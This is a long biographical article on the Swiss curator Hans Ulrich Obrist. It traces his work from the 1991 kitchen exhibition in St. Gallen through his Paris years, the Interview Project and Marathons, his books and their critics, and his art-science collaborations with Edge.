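# Hans Ulrich Obrist: a career from the kitchen exhibition to the Serpentine

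## The kitchen exhibition and the years in Paris, 1985–2006

Hans Ulrich Obrist (born May 1968) is a Swiss curator and the artistic director of the Serpentine, a free public gallery in Kensington Gardens, London. He put on his first exhibition in 1991 in the kitchen of his student flat in St. Gallen, in eastern Switzerland. From 1993 he worked for the Musée d'Art Moderne de la Ville de Paris, the city's museum of modern art. He joined the Serpentine as a co-director in 2006 and became its artistic director in 2016. In The Grand Tourist's *Hans Ulrich Obrist* (2025), a podcast interview, he gives two names for his role, the German *Ausstellungsmacher* (exhibition maker) and "junction maker", which the novelist J. G. Ballard suggested to him.

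Most of what is known about Obrist's early years comes from Obrist himself, and the details vary slightly between tellings. The Falmouth Convention's *Hans Ulrich Obrist*, a speaker's biography, gives his birthplace as Zurich, while other biographies give Weinfelden, a small town near Lake Constance. Obrist told The Grand Tourist that he was born in Zurich and that his parents then moved to the countryside, which accounts for both versions. He grew up in Weinfelden.

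### Night trains and studio visits

Weinfelden had perhaps nine thousand people and no upper secondary school, so Obrist took the train every day to school in Kreuzlingen, on the German border. His parents did not go to art museums. He saw art in everyday life instead, on the cover of the Swiss railway timetable and in the drawings of cows that a farmhand named Hans Krüsi sold among his flowers on Zurich's main shopping street. Obrist often tells these stories, always to explain why he shows art where people do not expect it. He bought postcards of artworks with his pocket money and hung small exhibitions of them in cardboard boxes. Obrist and Durbin (2025), in *A Portal to Possibilities*, trace that hobby to the art historian Aby Warburg, whose *Mnemosyne Atlas* of the 1920s arranged images in constellations.

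By 1985, when he was sixteen, Obrist was travelling to artists' studios by night train, according to *Life in Progress*, Penguin Random House's American page for his memoir. The first artist he visited was Claude Sandoz, who had drawn a timetable cover. Accounts differ on how he got the invitation. In *Hans Ulrich Obrist on Art as a Portal to Liberate Time*, an interview recorded in December 2025, he told Bailey that he wrote Sandoz a letter. In the version that Prospect's *In with the madding crowd* (2025) takes from the memoir, he left his telephone number with the receptionist at a Sandoz exhibition, and Sandoz rang the next day.

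Obrist met the Swiss artist duo Peter Fischli and David Weiss soon afterwards, while they were making *The Way Things Go*, a film of one long chain reaction. He had seen their work at the Kunsthalle Basel and asked to visit. The Kirkus review of *Ways of Curating* quotes him calling the visit "my eureka moment". Some biographies name them as the first artists he met, but he describes them only as the first with whom he had really long conversations, which is consistent with his having met Sandoz earlier.

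Obrist travelled cheaply, using a youth rail pass that covered a month of travel anywhere in Europe and sleeping on trains instead of in hotels. Each artist recommended others. He found some of them in the telephone book, and he called the painter Gerhard Richter from the payphone at his school. At first he could only ask questions, but after about a year and hundreds of visits he could tell artists in one city what he had seen in the last. He compares this to the way medieval monks carried learning between monasteries. As a child, he had seen the monks' manuscripts in the abbey library at St. Gallen.

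Fischli and Weiss also sent him to Rome to meet Alighiero Boetti, an Italian conceptual artist. Obrist (2008) gives his age at the time as 18 or 19 in *A Rule of the Game*. Boetti complained that curators and galleries only ever asked him for museum exhibitions, gallery shows, and perhaps art fairs or biennials. He wanted to exhibit in all the aeroplanes of an airline, but nobody had ever asked. He advised Obrist to find out what artists most wanted to make and then get it made, rather than fit art into a scheme fixed in advance. Obrist has since asked nearly everyone he interviews about their unrealised projects, his term for works they wanted to make and never could.

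### World Soup

Obrist studied economics and politics at the University of St. Gallen. He was already teaching himself art history and thought he should use university for something he could not learn alone. The teacher who mattered most to him was H. C. Binswanger, who directed the university's institute for economics and ecology. *The Kitchen Show*, an extract in The Paris Review from Obrist's 2014 book *Ways of Curating*, gives the fullest account of Binswanger's influence and of the exhibition that came out of it.

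Binswanger studied alchemy's influence on economics. A bank creates money for a company to make goods that do not yet exist. If the company sells the goods, the money is matched by real goods, and the bank can lend again, in theory forever. Binswanger thought the appeal of this was close to magic. He liked to tell how the Duke of Orleans dismissed his alchemists after the Scottish economist John Law set up a French bank issuing paper money in 1716, because printing notes worked better than trying to turn lead into gold. Binswanger held that endless growth was unsustainable and looked for ways to moderate it without abolishing markets.

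Obrist applied this to culture, concluding that when there are too many goods rather than too few, choosing among existing things becomes more valuable than producing more. This comes close to a justification of curating itself, but he published it more than twenty years after the lectures, and it is unclear how much of it he had worked out in 1991. The practical part of his account is easier to believe. He had seen the enormous exhibitions of the 1980s, thought them unsustainable after the crash of 1987, and wanted to try something small.

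Obrist had two models in mind, both exhibitions in people's homes. In 1974 Harald Szeemann, the best-known Swiss curator of the time, held a small exhibition about his grandfather, a hairdresser, in his own apartment in Bern. In 1986 the Belgian curator Jan Hoet organised *Chambres d'Amis* ("rooms of friends"), for which more than fifty artists made works for as many private homes around Ghent. Hoet's exhibition was as large as many museum shows, but Obrist took its intimacy as his model.

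The idea of using the kitchen came from artists, but accounts differ on which ones. Prospect credits the French artist Christian Boltanski alone. In The Paris Review extract, Boltanski and Fischli and Weiss separately tell Obrist that he is looking too hard and that the answer may be in his own flat, like the letter in plain view in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter". The kitchen then occurs to all of them together. Obrist never cooked and kept books and papers in the kitchen. In other interviews, the artists tell him to clear the books out.

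Fischli and Weiss wanted to turn the room into a working kitchen, and Boltanski wanted something hidden. Obrist accepted both. In the large cupboard above the sink, Fischli and Weiss built a kind of altar of catering packs: a five-kilogram bag of noodles, five litres of ketchup, tinned vegetables and huge bottles of sauce. The oversized packs made adults feel as small as children. Under the sink, where the rubbish bin would normally stand, Boltanski projected an image of a candle, which visitors could see only through the crack between the cabinet doors. In the refrigerator, the German artist Hans-Peter Feldmann put six dark marble eggs in the egg rack and a board with small feathers on the top shelf. Frédéric Bruly Bouabré, from Ivory Coast, contributed a drawing with a rose, a cup of coffee and a sliced fish.

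Accounts of the British artist Richard Wentworth's piece differ. Obrist's book describes a square mirrored plate resting on cans of food. Swissinfo's *The art of displaying art*, a 2009 interview, places the work in the sink, while according to Prospect, Wentworth reproduced the sink. A mirror in or near a sink would fit all three accounts, but no source describes the work that way. Wentworth also titled the exhibition *World Soup*, and Fischli and Weiss photographed it. The only exhibit anyone ate was a chocolate pudding. The rest of the food went back to the artists, who kept it in their basements until it began to rot.

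The show lasted three months and cost about $300. Obrist told Field (1999), in *An object lesson in what goes where*, that 30 people came. In 2009 he told Swissinfo that the number was 29, which he repeated to The Grand Tourist, and in December 2025 he told Bailey it was 27. Thirty is the earliest figure and sounds rounded. Very few of the people who know about *World Soup* saw it. The rest know it from photographs, the book Obrist made afterwards and word of mouth, and he has said that exhibitions can turn into rumours.

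The rumour has picked up errors. The publisher's page for Penguin's *Ways of Curating* moves the show to a "tiny Zurich kitchen in 1986", and the one for Penguin's *Life in Progress* has Zurich again. Both are wrong. Obrist consistently names St. Gallen, where he was a student, and the year was 1991. (1986 was the year of Hoet's exhibition in Ghent, which may be how the date slipped in.)

Fischli and Weiss sent Jean de Loisy, a curator at the Cartier Foundation in Paris, to see the kitchen exhibition. Obrist offered to drive him to the airport in his parents' old Volvo, but forgot to fill the tank, and they ran out of petrol on the motorway. De Loisy missed his flight, and their long conversation led to a grant at the foundation. Obrist is the only source for this story, but the grant did take him to Paris, where he next got a job at the city's museum of modern art.

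### Aeroplanes, a hotel room and instructions

The artists had set the terms in St. Gallen, as Boetti had recommended, but Boetti's own wish was not fulfilled until some six years after the conversation in Rome. Obrist began working with museum in progress, a Viennese art organisation he described to Field as "no building, just a fax machine and an email address", and together they approached Austrian Airlines. Boetti's exhibition ran on the airline's planes from January to December 1993.

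Boetti's *Cieli ad alta quota*, roughly "high-altitude skies", showed aeroplanes scattered across open sky, in six versions. According to museum in progress, Obrist chose the artist, and the airline and the engineering company Asea Brown Boveri provided a double-page spread in each issue of the in-flight magazine, *Sky Lines*, published six times a year. Passengers could also ask the cabin crew for the picture as a jigsaw puzzle, cut to the size of their folding table. MoMA's catalogue entry for its own set, *Cieli ad alta quota No. 1-6 from Museum in Progress*, lists the puzzles as an edition of 4,000.

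Boetti's work thus appeared across the whole fleet in print and as puzzles, with nothing hung in the cabins. In museum in progress' *Cieli ad alta quota* (1992), written shortly before the launch, the organisers argued that this suited the work, because a group of planes in one patch of sky always implies more planes beyond the edge of the picture, and an exhibition spread along flight routes extends that idea. The following year Obrist gave the pages to the German artist Andreas Slominski for a series called *Flying Carpets*.

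Other projects of these years also began with an unusual place and artists willing to use it. In Switzerland he showed Boltanski in a monastery library and Richter in the house at Sils Maria where Nietzsche had stayed. He also set up a small museum dedicated to the writer Robert Walser in the restaurant where Walser used to stop on his long walks. In 1993, in room 763 of the Hotel Carlton Palace in Paris, he made an exhibition that kept changing while it was open.

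*do it*, from the same period, was not tied to any place. Artists wrote instructions that anyone could carry out. The exhibition could travel as text, and each city produced its own version of the works because people interpreted the instructions differently in different rooms. Fondazione Antonio Ratti's *Et et au lieu de ni ni au lieu de o*, the page for a lecture Obrist gave in 1996, dates the series from 1993, while The Falmouth Convention lists it under 1994. Most likely, one date refers to the idea and the other to the first showing.

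### A migratory curator

French museums normally recruited curators from particular schools, and Obrist had attended none of them. Suzanne Pagé, who became his mentor at the museum in Paris, gave him the newly created role of "migratory curator". He was to travel, bring back what he found, and place it in parts of the building that were not galleries.

The resulting series was *Migrateurs*. According to the library record at Stroom, a Dutch art centre, artists worked in the lobby, the bookshop, the café and the hallways between exhibition rooms, and each project had a small, inexpensive catalogue. In a 1996 lecture, Obrist also listed the façade and the offices. The Mexican artist Gabriel Orozco's project took place in February and March 1995 and had an eight-page catalogue. Field best remembered the project by the Scottish artist Douglas Gordon, who got into the museum's telephone system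 and put graffiti in the toilets.

Gordon's project also helps to show that Obrist started at the museum in 1993, before taking a fuller post there in 2000. The Falmouth Convention and Swissinfo both date his curatorship from 2000, and he told Swissinfo that until then he had been a free, independent curator. The White Review's *Interview with Hans Ulrich Obrist* has him starting in 1993. The library entry in Van Abbemuseum's *Migrateurs* gives the dates of Gordon's project as 7 April to 9 May 1993, and Field reported in December 1999 that Obrist had worked at the museum part-time for the past six years. Obrist told Bailey that independent curators mostly get to do group shows, and that he took on more responsibility inside the museum around 2000 because he wanted to spend a year or two at a time on a single artist.

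*Migrateurs* is slightly at odds with Boetti's advice. The artists could choose their corner of the building, but the curator set the format, which stayed the same for every artist. Obrist has warned that every exhibition has a "rule of the game", and that the art may end up illustrating the rule if the curator sets it first. His remedy is to begin by listening to artists. That worked in the kitchen, where the rule came from the artists. Such listening is harder to sustain in a series that runs for years, although Gordon's telephone calls suggest that a fixed rule could still leave an artist plenty of room.

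### Cities on the Move and Utopia Station

Another of Obrist's teachers was the German exhibition maker Kasper König. König had commissioned Fischli and Weiss to make a never-melting snowman for a power plant in Saarbrücken, and the artists were late with their model. Obrist, who had just passed his driving test, strapped the model into the passenger seat and drove through the night to deliver it. König bought him breakfast and later gave him work. Obrist says that until then he had worked in a small and fragmented way, and that König taught him how to put together a big thematic show and how to make a book.

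Obrist's best-known large show of the 1990s was *Cities on the Move*, which he curated with Hou Hanru. It explored the rapid growth of cities in East and Southeast Asia through art, architecture and film. It toured from 1997 to 1999 (the Ratti page gives 1996 to 2000), including stops at the Secession in Vienna, the CAPC museum in Bordeaux and the Hayward Gallery in London. The curators added to the exhibition and altered it in each city. The Dutch architect Rem Koolhaas designed the installation at the Hayward.

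Obrist had borrowed the principle from architects. Yona Friedman had told him that nobody can plan a city from above, because nobody knows whether the next person in the street will turn left or right, and that a curator with a checklist should have the same worry. Changing a show on tour also makes it possible to improve it. While the show was still touring, in Finland, Obrist told Field, "I don't think 'Cities on the Move' was a particularly good exhibition at first." He said that shows which never change on tour "just become like Starbucks", and he thought it a mistake to treat any exhibition as a definitive statement.

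That same month, December 1999, he opened a much smaller exhibition in London, at the house that the architect Sir John Soane had turned into a museum of his own collection. Obrist organised it with the artist Cerith Wyn Evans, who contributed a barely noticeable change to the sound of the bells. The works had numbers but no labels, as in Soane's own displays, and there were no explanatory panels. Obrist likens the exhibition to *World Soup*, since neither began from a master plan and the artists shared the general work in both. For the Soane exhibition, for example, Richard Hamilton designed the poster and Douglas Gordon supplied the title, *Retrace Your Steps: Remember Tomorrow*.

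By then he was travelling for six or seven months of the year according to Field, and for about 300 days by his own later estimate. The pay was poor. "It's catastrophic," he said when Field asked about money. He had already worked on the first Manifesta, a roving European biennial, in 1996 and the first Berlin Biennale in 1998, and he spent more of the following decade on exhibitions of that size. He co-curated *Utopia Station*, part of the Venice Biennale, in 2003, and worked on the Dakar biennial in 2004 and the Moscow biennial in 2005.

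Obrist could not exhibit actual buildings at the museum in Paris. It could have shown models and drawings, but he regarded those as documentation and thought that a museum that shows real paintings should show real buildings. The Serpentine in London had commissioned an architect to build a temporary pavilion on its lawn every summer since 2000. When its director, Julia Peyton-Jones, invited him to join her in 2006, he gave the pavilions as one of his main reasons for accepting.

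## Interviews, Marathons and books

In his first year at the Serpentine, Obrist held a 24-hour public interview in its summer pavilion. He had by then been recording conversations for well over a decade, first with artists and later with architects, writers and scientists. He calls this the Interview Project, and most of his books come out of it. Art Africa dates the first interview to 1985, the time of his earliest studio visits. The exhibition page *Hans-Ulrich Obrist Archives*, from the arts centre LUMA Arles in the south of France, says the project began in earnest in the early 1990s, when the film-maker Jonas Mekas encouraged him to film his conversations. The earlier date probably marks the first conversation and the later one the start of systematic recording.

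### How he interviews

Obrist modelled his interviews on two books, Pierre Cabanne's conversations with Marcel Duchamp and David Sylvester's with the painter Francis Bacon. In *Reconstructing the art of conversation*, Obrist writes that he read them as a student and that they "brought me to art". (This seems unlikely unless he read them at school, since he was already visiting studios in his teens.) Sylvester spoke to Bacon over three long sessions, and Obrist also goes back to the same people, for years if he can. He interviewed the Martinican philosopher and poet Édouard Glissant nine times before Glissant died in 2011, according to the European Review of Books. He recorded at least fifteen hours of conversation with the Lebanese-American poet and painter Etel Adnan, continuing until her death in 2021.

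*The Art of the Artist Interview* (Simonini, 2013) gives the fullest description of how Obrist conducts an interview. He reads everything he can find about the person and tries to get to know them socially beforehand. At the session, they chat until the atmosphere seems right, and then he sets a small video camera on a tripod and begins. At some point he usually abandons most of his preparation, and he says he has to over-prepare to have the confidence to do that. He looks for subjects the person has not discussed in public, which is why he interviewed Richter about architecture. The work pays just enough to cover the transcription.

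Some interviews take other forms. *In Conversation with Julian Assange, Part II* (Obrist, 2011) describes how Obrist emailed Hans-Peter Feldmann one question a day and Feldmann answered each with a picture. The sculptor Louise Bourgeois answered in drawings. The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who for a long time did not want to give interviews, eventually posted Obrist handwritten notes, some only a sentence long.

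Obrist asks Boetti's question about unrealised projects in almost every interview. He told Simonini that it was the only question he always asked, because people rarely talk about the things they dream of making, and talking can help to get them made. By 2025, when Olunkwa interviewed him for November magazine, he had other regular questions, including "Who do you think with?" and a request for advice to a young artist or poet. He credits the novelist Doris Lessing, one of his interviewees, with extending the original question to projects that people do not even dare to conceive.

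Obrist has had more success collecting unrealised projects than getting them made. In 1997 he co-edited *Unbuilt Roads*, a book of 107 of them, and he says his archive now holds thousands. He also spoke at the Berlin opening of e-flux's *Agency of Unrealized Projects*, an exhibition on the same theme. Boetti's aeroplane project did go ahead. Adnan, who had wanted to be an architect, drew her ideal house for one of Obrist's exhibitions, and he still hopes someone will build it. Obrist's own unrealised projects include a novel he stopped writing at page ten and an exhibition of other people's unrealised projects.

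Another of his habits came from the German artist Rosemarie Trockel, who told him to interview very old people because they have seen the most. By the time he spoke to The White Review, he had visited thirty-eight people in their mid-nineties or older, including the novelist Nathalie Sarraute. He had noticed that there was very little about many of them online. He calls the project "a protest against forgetting", a phrase he borrowed from the historian Eric Hobsbawm.

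### The Assange interview

Obrist's long conversation with Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, appeared in two parts in e-flux journal in 2011. Obrist wanted to trace Assange's work back to its beginnings and hear about the experiences and philosophy behind it. Assange was then fighting extradition to Sweden, where prosecutors wanted to question him about alleged sexual offences, which he denied. In his introduction to *In Conversation with Julian Assange, Part I*, Obrist wrote that he "was not interested in his court case or private life".

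These terms gave Assange room for ideas that a news interview would probably have cut. One long answer, which Rhizome's *RECOMMENDED READING* reprinted, is about how to name a text on the internet. A web address for the King James Bible at Project Gutenberg, a free online library, works only as long as Project Gutenberg survives and the companies that register domain names keep pointing to it. Assange wanted to calculate a name from the text itself, so that nobody would have to register it and no company could attach it to a different text. This had practical importance for Assange, whose work was publishing documents that governments wanted to suppress.

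The same terms made it easy for Assange to argue his own case. In a passage from the second part, also reprinted by Rhizome, he says that the American national security sector, public and private, flourishes because secrecy shields it from accountability, and that WikiLeaks holds it to account. He adds that making such publication illegal would increase that sector's power at the expense of Wall Street. The claim needs evidence, and he doesn't address whether a leak can also harm people named in the documents, but nobody interrupts him in the passage. An interviewer interested in the philosophy behind the work has little reason to press him on either point.

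For the second part of the interview, Obrist brought in questions from eight artists and groups, including Ai Weiwei, Martha Rosler and the Danish collective Superflex. This broadened the conversation but probably made it harder for any one questioner to follow up. Obrist's method works better with people who have thought a great deal and seldom been asked about it than with someone whose account is in dispute.

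### From conversation to Marathon

Obrist invented the interview Marathon in Stuttgart in 2005. A note in *Manifestos for the Future* (Obrist, 2010) describes it as a cross between a panel discussion, an exhibition and a performance. He told Simonini that he had open-air music festivals in mind, where people come and go or fall asleep while the event carries on.

The best-known Marathon took place at the Serpentine in 2006. Obrist and Rem Koolhaas interviewed more than seventy people over 24 hours in that year's pavilion, which Koolhaas had designed with the structural designer Cecil Balmond. Each interview averaged about twenty minutes, without breaks, much shorter than Sylvester's sessions with Bacon. Obrist has said that interviewing allows him "slowness", but a Marathon gives the person answering little of that and offers breadth instead. Obrist wanted "to make a portrait of a city",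 and each guest picked up the subject of London where the last had left it.

The book of the event, *The London Dialogues*, keeps to this idea. Simonini notes that it gives the exact time of each conversation but does not introduce the speakers or mention their professions. Someone has tidied the transcripts, though, since they don't contain a single "um". The oral historian Studs Terkel had advised Obrist to embrace imperfection in an interview, but the printed versions are more polished. A historian who needs the exact words would need the recordings.

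The Serpentine made the Marathon an annual event. Obrist and the artist Olafur Eliasson replaced interviews with experiments in 2007, and the Manifesto Marathon of October 2008 was about what a manifesto could be now that few artists work in organised groups. The speakers included Hobsbawm, the artist Tino Sehgal and the novelist Tom McCarthy. A Poetry Marathon followed in 2009, and that December Obrist and Koolhaas took the interview version to Shenzhen in southern China. For the Venice architecture biennale of 2010, Obrist held the interviews over six days and then showed them on monitors until November. Visitors could also watch the entire 2006 Marathon there, according to Institute of the 21st Century's *Two new iterations of Hans Ulrich Obrist's ongoing Interview Project* (2010).

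### The books

By 2015 Obrist had published about forty volumes of interviews, a figure that *The lives of the artists, according to Hans Ulrich Obrist* (Griffin, 2015) takes from a New Yorker profile. The largest are the two volumes of *Interviews* (2003 and 2010), at about a thousand pages each. The Conversation Series gives most of its subjects a short book each. It began in 2006 with the cartoonist Robert Crumb and had reached number 22, on Jeff Koons, by 2012.

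*Lives of the Artists, Lives of the Architects* (2015) is the most accessible of the collections. It contains edited extracts from conversations with fourteen artists and five architects, and its title refers to Giorgio Vasari's sixteenth-century *Lives*, which Obrist had read when he was young. Güner (2015), reviewing the book for The Independent, found the talk entertaining and sometimes revealing but complained that few of the references are explained, so that reading it is like eavesdropping on art-world insiders. She liked David Hockney best and got least from Bourgeois, whose interview is the shortest. When Obrist suddenly asks the performance artist Marina Abramović what she thinks of Michael Jackson, she replies that his was a good end, because an artist has to know when to stop working and how to die.

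*A Brief History of Curating* (2008) also consists of interviews, which together form a history of Obrist's own profession. Most of the eleven interviewees are museum directors and exhibition makers. They include Harald Szeemann, Pontus Hultén (the first director of the Centre Pompidou's museum in Paris) and the American critic Lucy Lippard. When Obrist asked Anne d'Harnoncourt, former director of the Philadelphia Museum of Art, for her advice to young curators, she told them to look, and then to look again, "because nothing replaces looking". The book is dedicated to the memory of six of the eleven. It is the best evidence for the "protest against forgetting", because more than half of the interviewees had died by the time it came out.

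Obrist wrote *Ways of Curating* (2014) with the writer and artist Asad Raza. It covers the kitchen exhibition, his early travels and the people he regards as his predecessors, from Henry Cole, an organiser of the Great Exhibition of 1851, to Szeemann and Kasper König. It also sets out his working principles, one of which is that every exhibition should invent a new rule of the game. In *On the Road with HUO*, Dillon called the book brisk, eclectic and "at times maddening".

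The memoir, *Life in Progress*, came out in French in 2023 and in David Watson's English translation in 2025. The American edition has 160 pages. Reviewers disagreed about the book. Obrist traces his sense of urgency to a car accident that nearly killed him as a child, at six according to Publishers Weekly and at seven according to what he told Olunkwa. He also describes a London taxi driver telling him that museums are not "for the likes of us", to which he responded by planning a series of exhibitions in the street. Publishers Weekly thought readers would find the book inspiring, and The Irish Times' *Life in Progress by Hans Ulrich Obrist* praised its "infectious enthusiasm".

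Prospect's unimpressed reviewer complained that sentences beginning "I met" or "I called" always end in a list of names, and that Obrist says he was obsessed with Robert Walser without explaining why. The complaint seems fair, particularly because Obrist can explain the obsession. He told Olunkwa that Walser's long solitary walks remind him of his own wandering, and that the tiny script of Walser's late manuscripts started his interest in handwriting. Obrist appears to need an interviewer to draw out such explanations, as he does when he interviews other people.

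The Norman Foster Foundation and Ivorypress have announced that they are preparing a catalogue raisonné, a complete list that scholars usually compile for an artist's works. It will cover more than 400 exhibitions Obrist made between 1991 and 2025. *do it*, which he started with Boltanski and the French artist Bertrand Lavier, will have a central place in it. The editors asked former collaborators to send in photographs and letters by 30 April 2026 and gave no publication date. The format is an odd fit for Obrist, who wrote in *Ways of Curating* that he does not believe in the creativity of the curator.

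### The archive and its critics

Estimates of the size of the interview archive vary, and none of the sources explains its count. Campens, in *Curatorial practice #2*, put it at about 2,000 hours in 2010, and Obrist wrote "over 2000" the following year. The New Yorker gave 2,400 hours. Olunkwa's introduction still says "over 2,000" in 2025, which is true but must be well out of date, as Obrist never stopped recording. LUMA Arles counted around 4,000 conversations in 2021, whereas Prospect credits him with "more than 1,000" staged interviews, perhaps meaning only those in front of an audience.

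The American art historian Hal Foster has twice questioned the purpose of all this talk. In *Arty Party*, Foster (2003) reviewed the first volume of *Interviews* along with two books by the French curator Nicolas Bourriaud. He thought the interviews were sometimes a model of conversation between disciplines and sometimes a Babel. He objected more broadly to a group of artists and curators who treated conversation and collaboration as good in themselves. He quoted Obrist's remark that collaboration is the answer, "but what is the question?" Foster's point was that earlier collectives, such as those formed around AIDS activism, had collaborated for a specific purpose.

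Twelve years later, in *Exhibitionists* (2015), an essay on *Ways of Curating* for the London Review of Books, Foster applied the argument to the Marathons. He accepted that Obrist was earnest about his artists and did not count him among the flashy exhibition makers. But he thought Obrist paid too little attention to the quality of the talk or the sort of community it produced. He doubted that any viewer or reader could ever get through the archive, and joked that all this curating might need a curator. The protest against forgetting, he wrote, could turn out to be "a fast track to oblivion". He also found that Obrist's restless networking closely matched an economy that expects people to be always working and connected.

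The letter the London Review printed in response came from a reader who wanted to correct Foster on Henry Cole. Obrist had already touched on the problem in an interview with The White Review, when the interviewer suggested that a world without forgetting would be hell. He answered that "you have to remember things before you can forget them". That is a reason to record people, especially the ninety-year-olds, but it does not help anyone find their way through thousands of hours of video.

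Obrist and his collaborators had tried to deal with this before Foster raised it. The Institute of the 21st Century, a non-profit organisation led by Bettina Korek, set out to put the interviews online. Starkwhite's *Hans Ulrich Obrist's Institute of the 21st Century* describes a plan for a searchable database, which Art Africa expected to take two or three years from the launch. For the 2010 Venice biennale, a design school in Karlsruhe had cut Obrist's interviews with the architect Cedric Price into hundreds of clips. A website could assemble these into an imaginary conversation between the user and Price, who had died in 2003. Even so, much of the project was still unpublished when Simonini wrote about it in 2013.

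Since 2021 LUMA Arles, where Obrist is a senior adviser, has been showing the archive one person at a time. It began with more than six hours of Glissant on eight screens, followed by the fifteen hours of Adnan, which the public had never seen. Later chapters covered the artists Gustav Metzger and Maria Lassnig. *Hans Ulrich Obrist Archives Chapter 6*, which runs from May 2026 to the end of March 2027, is about the architect Zaha Hadid and includes unseen interviews that Obrist filmed with her between 2001 and 2013. The series is much like the curating that Foster joked about, but at about one person a year it will not cover all 4,000 conversations.

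## Scientists, Edge and his writing on AI

Obrist has brought science into his interviews and exhibitions, but he started out "completely ignorant about science", as he said in a 2008 conversation with John Brockman, the New York literary agent who founded the website Edge. In 1993 Christa Maar telephoned him after reading an article about his exhibitions in aeroplanes and hotel rooms. She and Hubert Burda were setting up the Academy of the Third Millennium in Munich, which held meetings between scientists, architects, artists and scholars.

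The other guests included the German neuroscientists Ernst Pöppel and Wolf Singer. Obrist, who had never met a scientist before, said nothing at the first meetings and then began to read systematically. Maar also rang him whenever a well-known scientist visited Paris and told him to show the visitor his museum. He told Claassen in *Artfacts.Net Interview with Hans-Ulrich Obrist* (2007) that he took the neurobiologist Semir Zeki round a Mark Rothko exhibition, and that Zeki explained what happens in the brain when someone looks at a Rothko.

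Obrist later told the story differently. In a 2015 Nautilus interview, *Art's Biggest Wheel Turns Toward Science*, he says he realised he could not understand the forces affecting art without understanding science. He went to Brussels to meet the chemist Ilya Prigogine, and artists who wanted to work with scientists encouraged him to bring the two groups together. He does not mention Maar's call. Both accounts may be true, but the earlier one is more convincing about how his involvement with science began, because it is specific and not very flattering. The remark about forces closely follows a sentence by the museum director Alexander Dorner that Obrist had been quoting since at least 2001.

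### Coffee breaks and laboratories

In 1995 Maar asked Obrist for an exhibition to accompany *Mind Revolution*, a Munich conference on computers and the brain. Obrist did not want artists to illustrate a scientific conference, so he suggested that they visit Pöppel's research centre at Jülich, near Cologne, which had hundreds of laboratories. The artists he proposed included Douglas Gordon, Carsten Höller, Matt Mullican and Rosemarie Trockel.

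Obrist and Pöppel also planned a conference at Jülich, but decided that artists and scientists who had never met would feel put on the spot. A few hours before the start, they cancelled the whole programme except the coffee break, reasoning that the most important things at a conference happen there. They kept everything else, including the badges, the T-shirts, the bags with the speakers' CVs and the morning bus from the hotel. The artists visited whichever laboratories interested them, and at the end everybody described their impressions for a short film.

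It is hard to tell what came of the meeting. The designer Bruce Mau wrote that it was "apparently" a great success and led to many collaborations, but he seems to have heard this from others. Obrist told Brockman that "incredible things happened", but gave no example beyond the laboratory visits. He also says that such encounters may take five or ten years to produce anything, which may be true but makes it hard to count almost any of them as a failure.

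Obrist curated *Laboratorium* with Barbara Vanderlinden in Antwerp in the summer of 1999, as part of the city's celebrations of the painter Anthony van Dyck's 400th birthday. The exhibition compared the artist's studio with the scientist's laboratory. People told the curators that Antwerp had no laboratories, but a team of researchers mapped the city and found dozens, which the public could visit on an open day. The Belgian artist Panamarenko declared his own studio a laboratory and kept the public out. Trockel set up a sleep laboratory, and the computer scientist Luc Steels worked on robots and colour recognition.

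The French philosopher Bruno Latour curated a show within the show, the "Theatre of Proof", in which artists and scientists presented old or new experiments in public. Obrist told Nautilus that they wanted to show how difficult it is to interpret an experiment, not to celebrate past successes. The philosopher Isabelle Stengers had a room where billiard balls rolled down slopes, as in Galileo's work on falling bodies. She asked whether Galileo had discovered his law by watching the balls, or had thought of it first and used them only to check it.

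Former West's *Research Library* lists *Laboratorium* as an important example of the interdisciplinary art projects of the late 1990s. Latour had been sceptical about exhibitions, but Obrist says he went on to curate three major ones. Obrist reports no result as definite from Jülich.

In July 2001 Obrist brought the coffee-break idea to Japan with *Bridge the Gap?*, which he organised with Akiko Miyake of the Center for Contemporary Art in Kitakyushu. They chose an old house so remote that busy guests could not leave straight after their lectures. It had rooms for private conversation, modelled on online chat rooms, and a reading room with all the speakers' books. The physicist Anton Zeilinger brought a quantum teleportation experiment in a small suitcase.

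In their announcement, *Bridge the Gap*, Miyake and Obrist (2001) promised to make the coffee break "a central forum". They also announced twelve lectures, and sessions from ten to five on each of the three days, so the event was closer to an ordinary conference in an unusual house than to the anti-conference it was described as. The organisers had hoped for a regular event, and it did continue. Storefront for Art and Architecture's *Bridge the Gap? 6* records a later edition that Miyake curated with Joseph Grima.

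The published dialogues from the project include an interview with the AI researcher William Clancey, then at NASA. In Obrist's *Dialogue & ex/CHANGE*, Clancey complains that his field treats knowledge as a substance and memory as the place where the brain stores it. A program can match descriptions of patients to diseases and appear to behave exactly like a doctor, but it leaves out how a real doctor arrives at a description, by talking to a person and examining them.

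Obrist replied that museums have the same problem, because they store knowledge and leave no room for anything unpredictable. He had found this view of museums in Dorner and in the American philosopher John Dewey, whose work Clancey was also using. The exchange is one of the few places where Obrist can be seen applying a particular scientific argument to his own work.

### Edge and the World Question Center

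Miyake and Obrist named Edge as a precedent for their gathering. Brockman had begun it as the Reality Club, a salon that met in different places, and put it online in 1997. Its contributors were scientists, technologists and writers, many of them his clients. Every year until 2018 he asked them all one question and published the answers on the website and usually as a book. BuzzFeed News reported in 2019, from Edge's tax filings, that Edge received nearly $857,000 in donations from 2001 to 2017, and that $638,000 of this came from foundations associated with the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It also reported that Edge earned about $1.48 million from books in the same period.

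Obrist interviewed Brockman for the magazine Art Orbit in the 1990s, and they have interviewed and written about each other ever since. *Intellectual Enzyme* (Obrist, 2014) is a short portrait of Brockman, written as a friend's tribute and containing no criticism. In it, Obrist complained that bringing artists into dialogue with technology, science or politics still broke a taboo, and praised Brockman for never accepting the separation of art from these fields.

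Both men had worked with the American conceptual artist James Lee Byars, and both took his *World Question Center* as a model. They date it to 1971, but De Witte Raaf's transcript, *The World Question Center*, shows that Belgian television broadcast a version on 28 November 1969. The 1971 date may refer to another version of the idea, in which Byars wanted to shut a hundred brilliant people in a room and have them ask one another the questions they were asking themselves.

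For the broadcast, Byars sat in a studio inside a ring of 29 people and telephoned well-known figures around the world. He asked each for a question that mattered to their own "evolution of knowledge". In Obrist's telling, Byars hung up the moment he had the question, but the calls were much messier than that. The heart surgeon Denton Cooley gave an opinion about people's resistance to change, and John Cage talked about the inventor Buckminster Fuller without asking anything. The Dutch writer Simon Vinkenoog said, "I have no questions, I have only answers." One man in Paris could hardly hear, and another in Los Angeles offered "Why?" and then asked if that was all.

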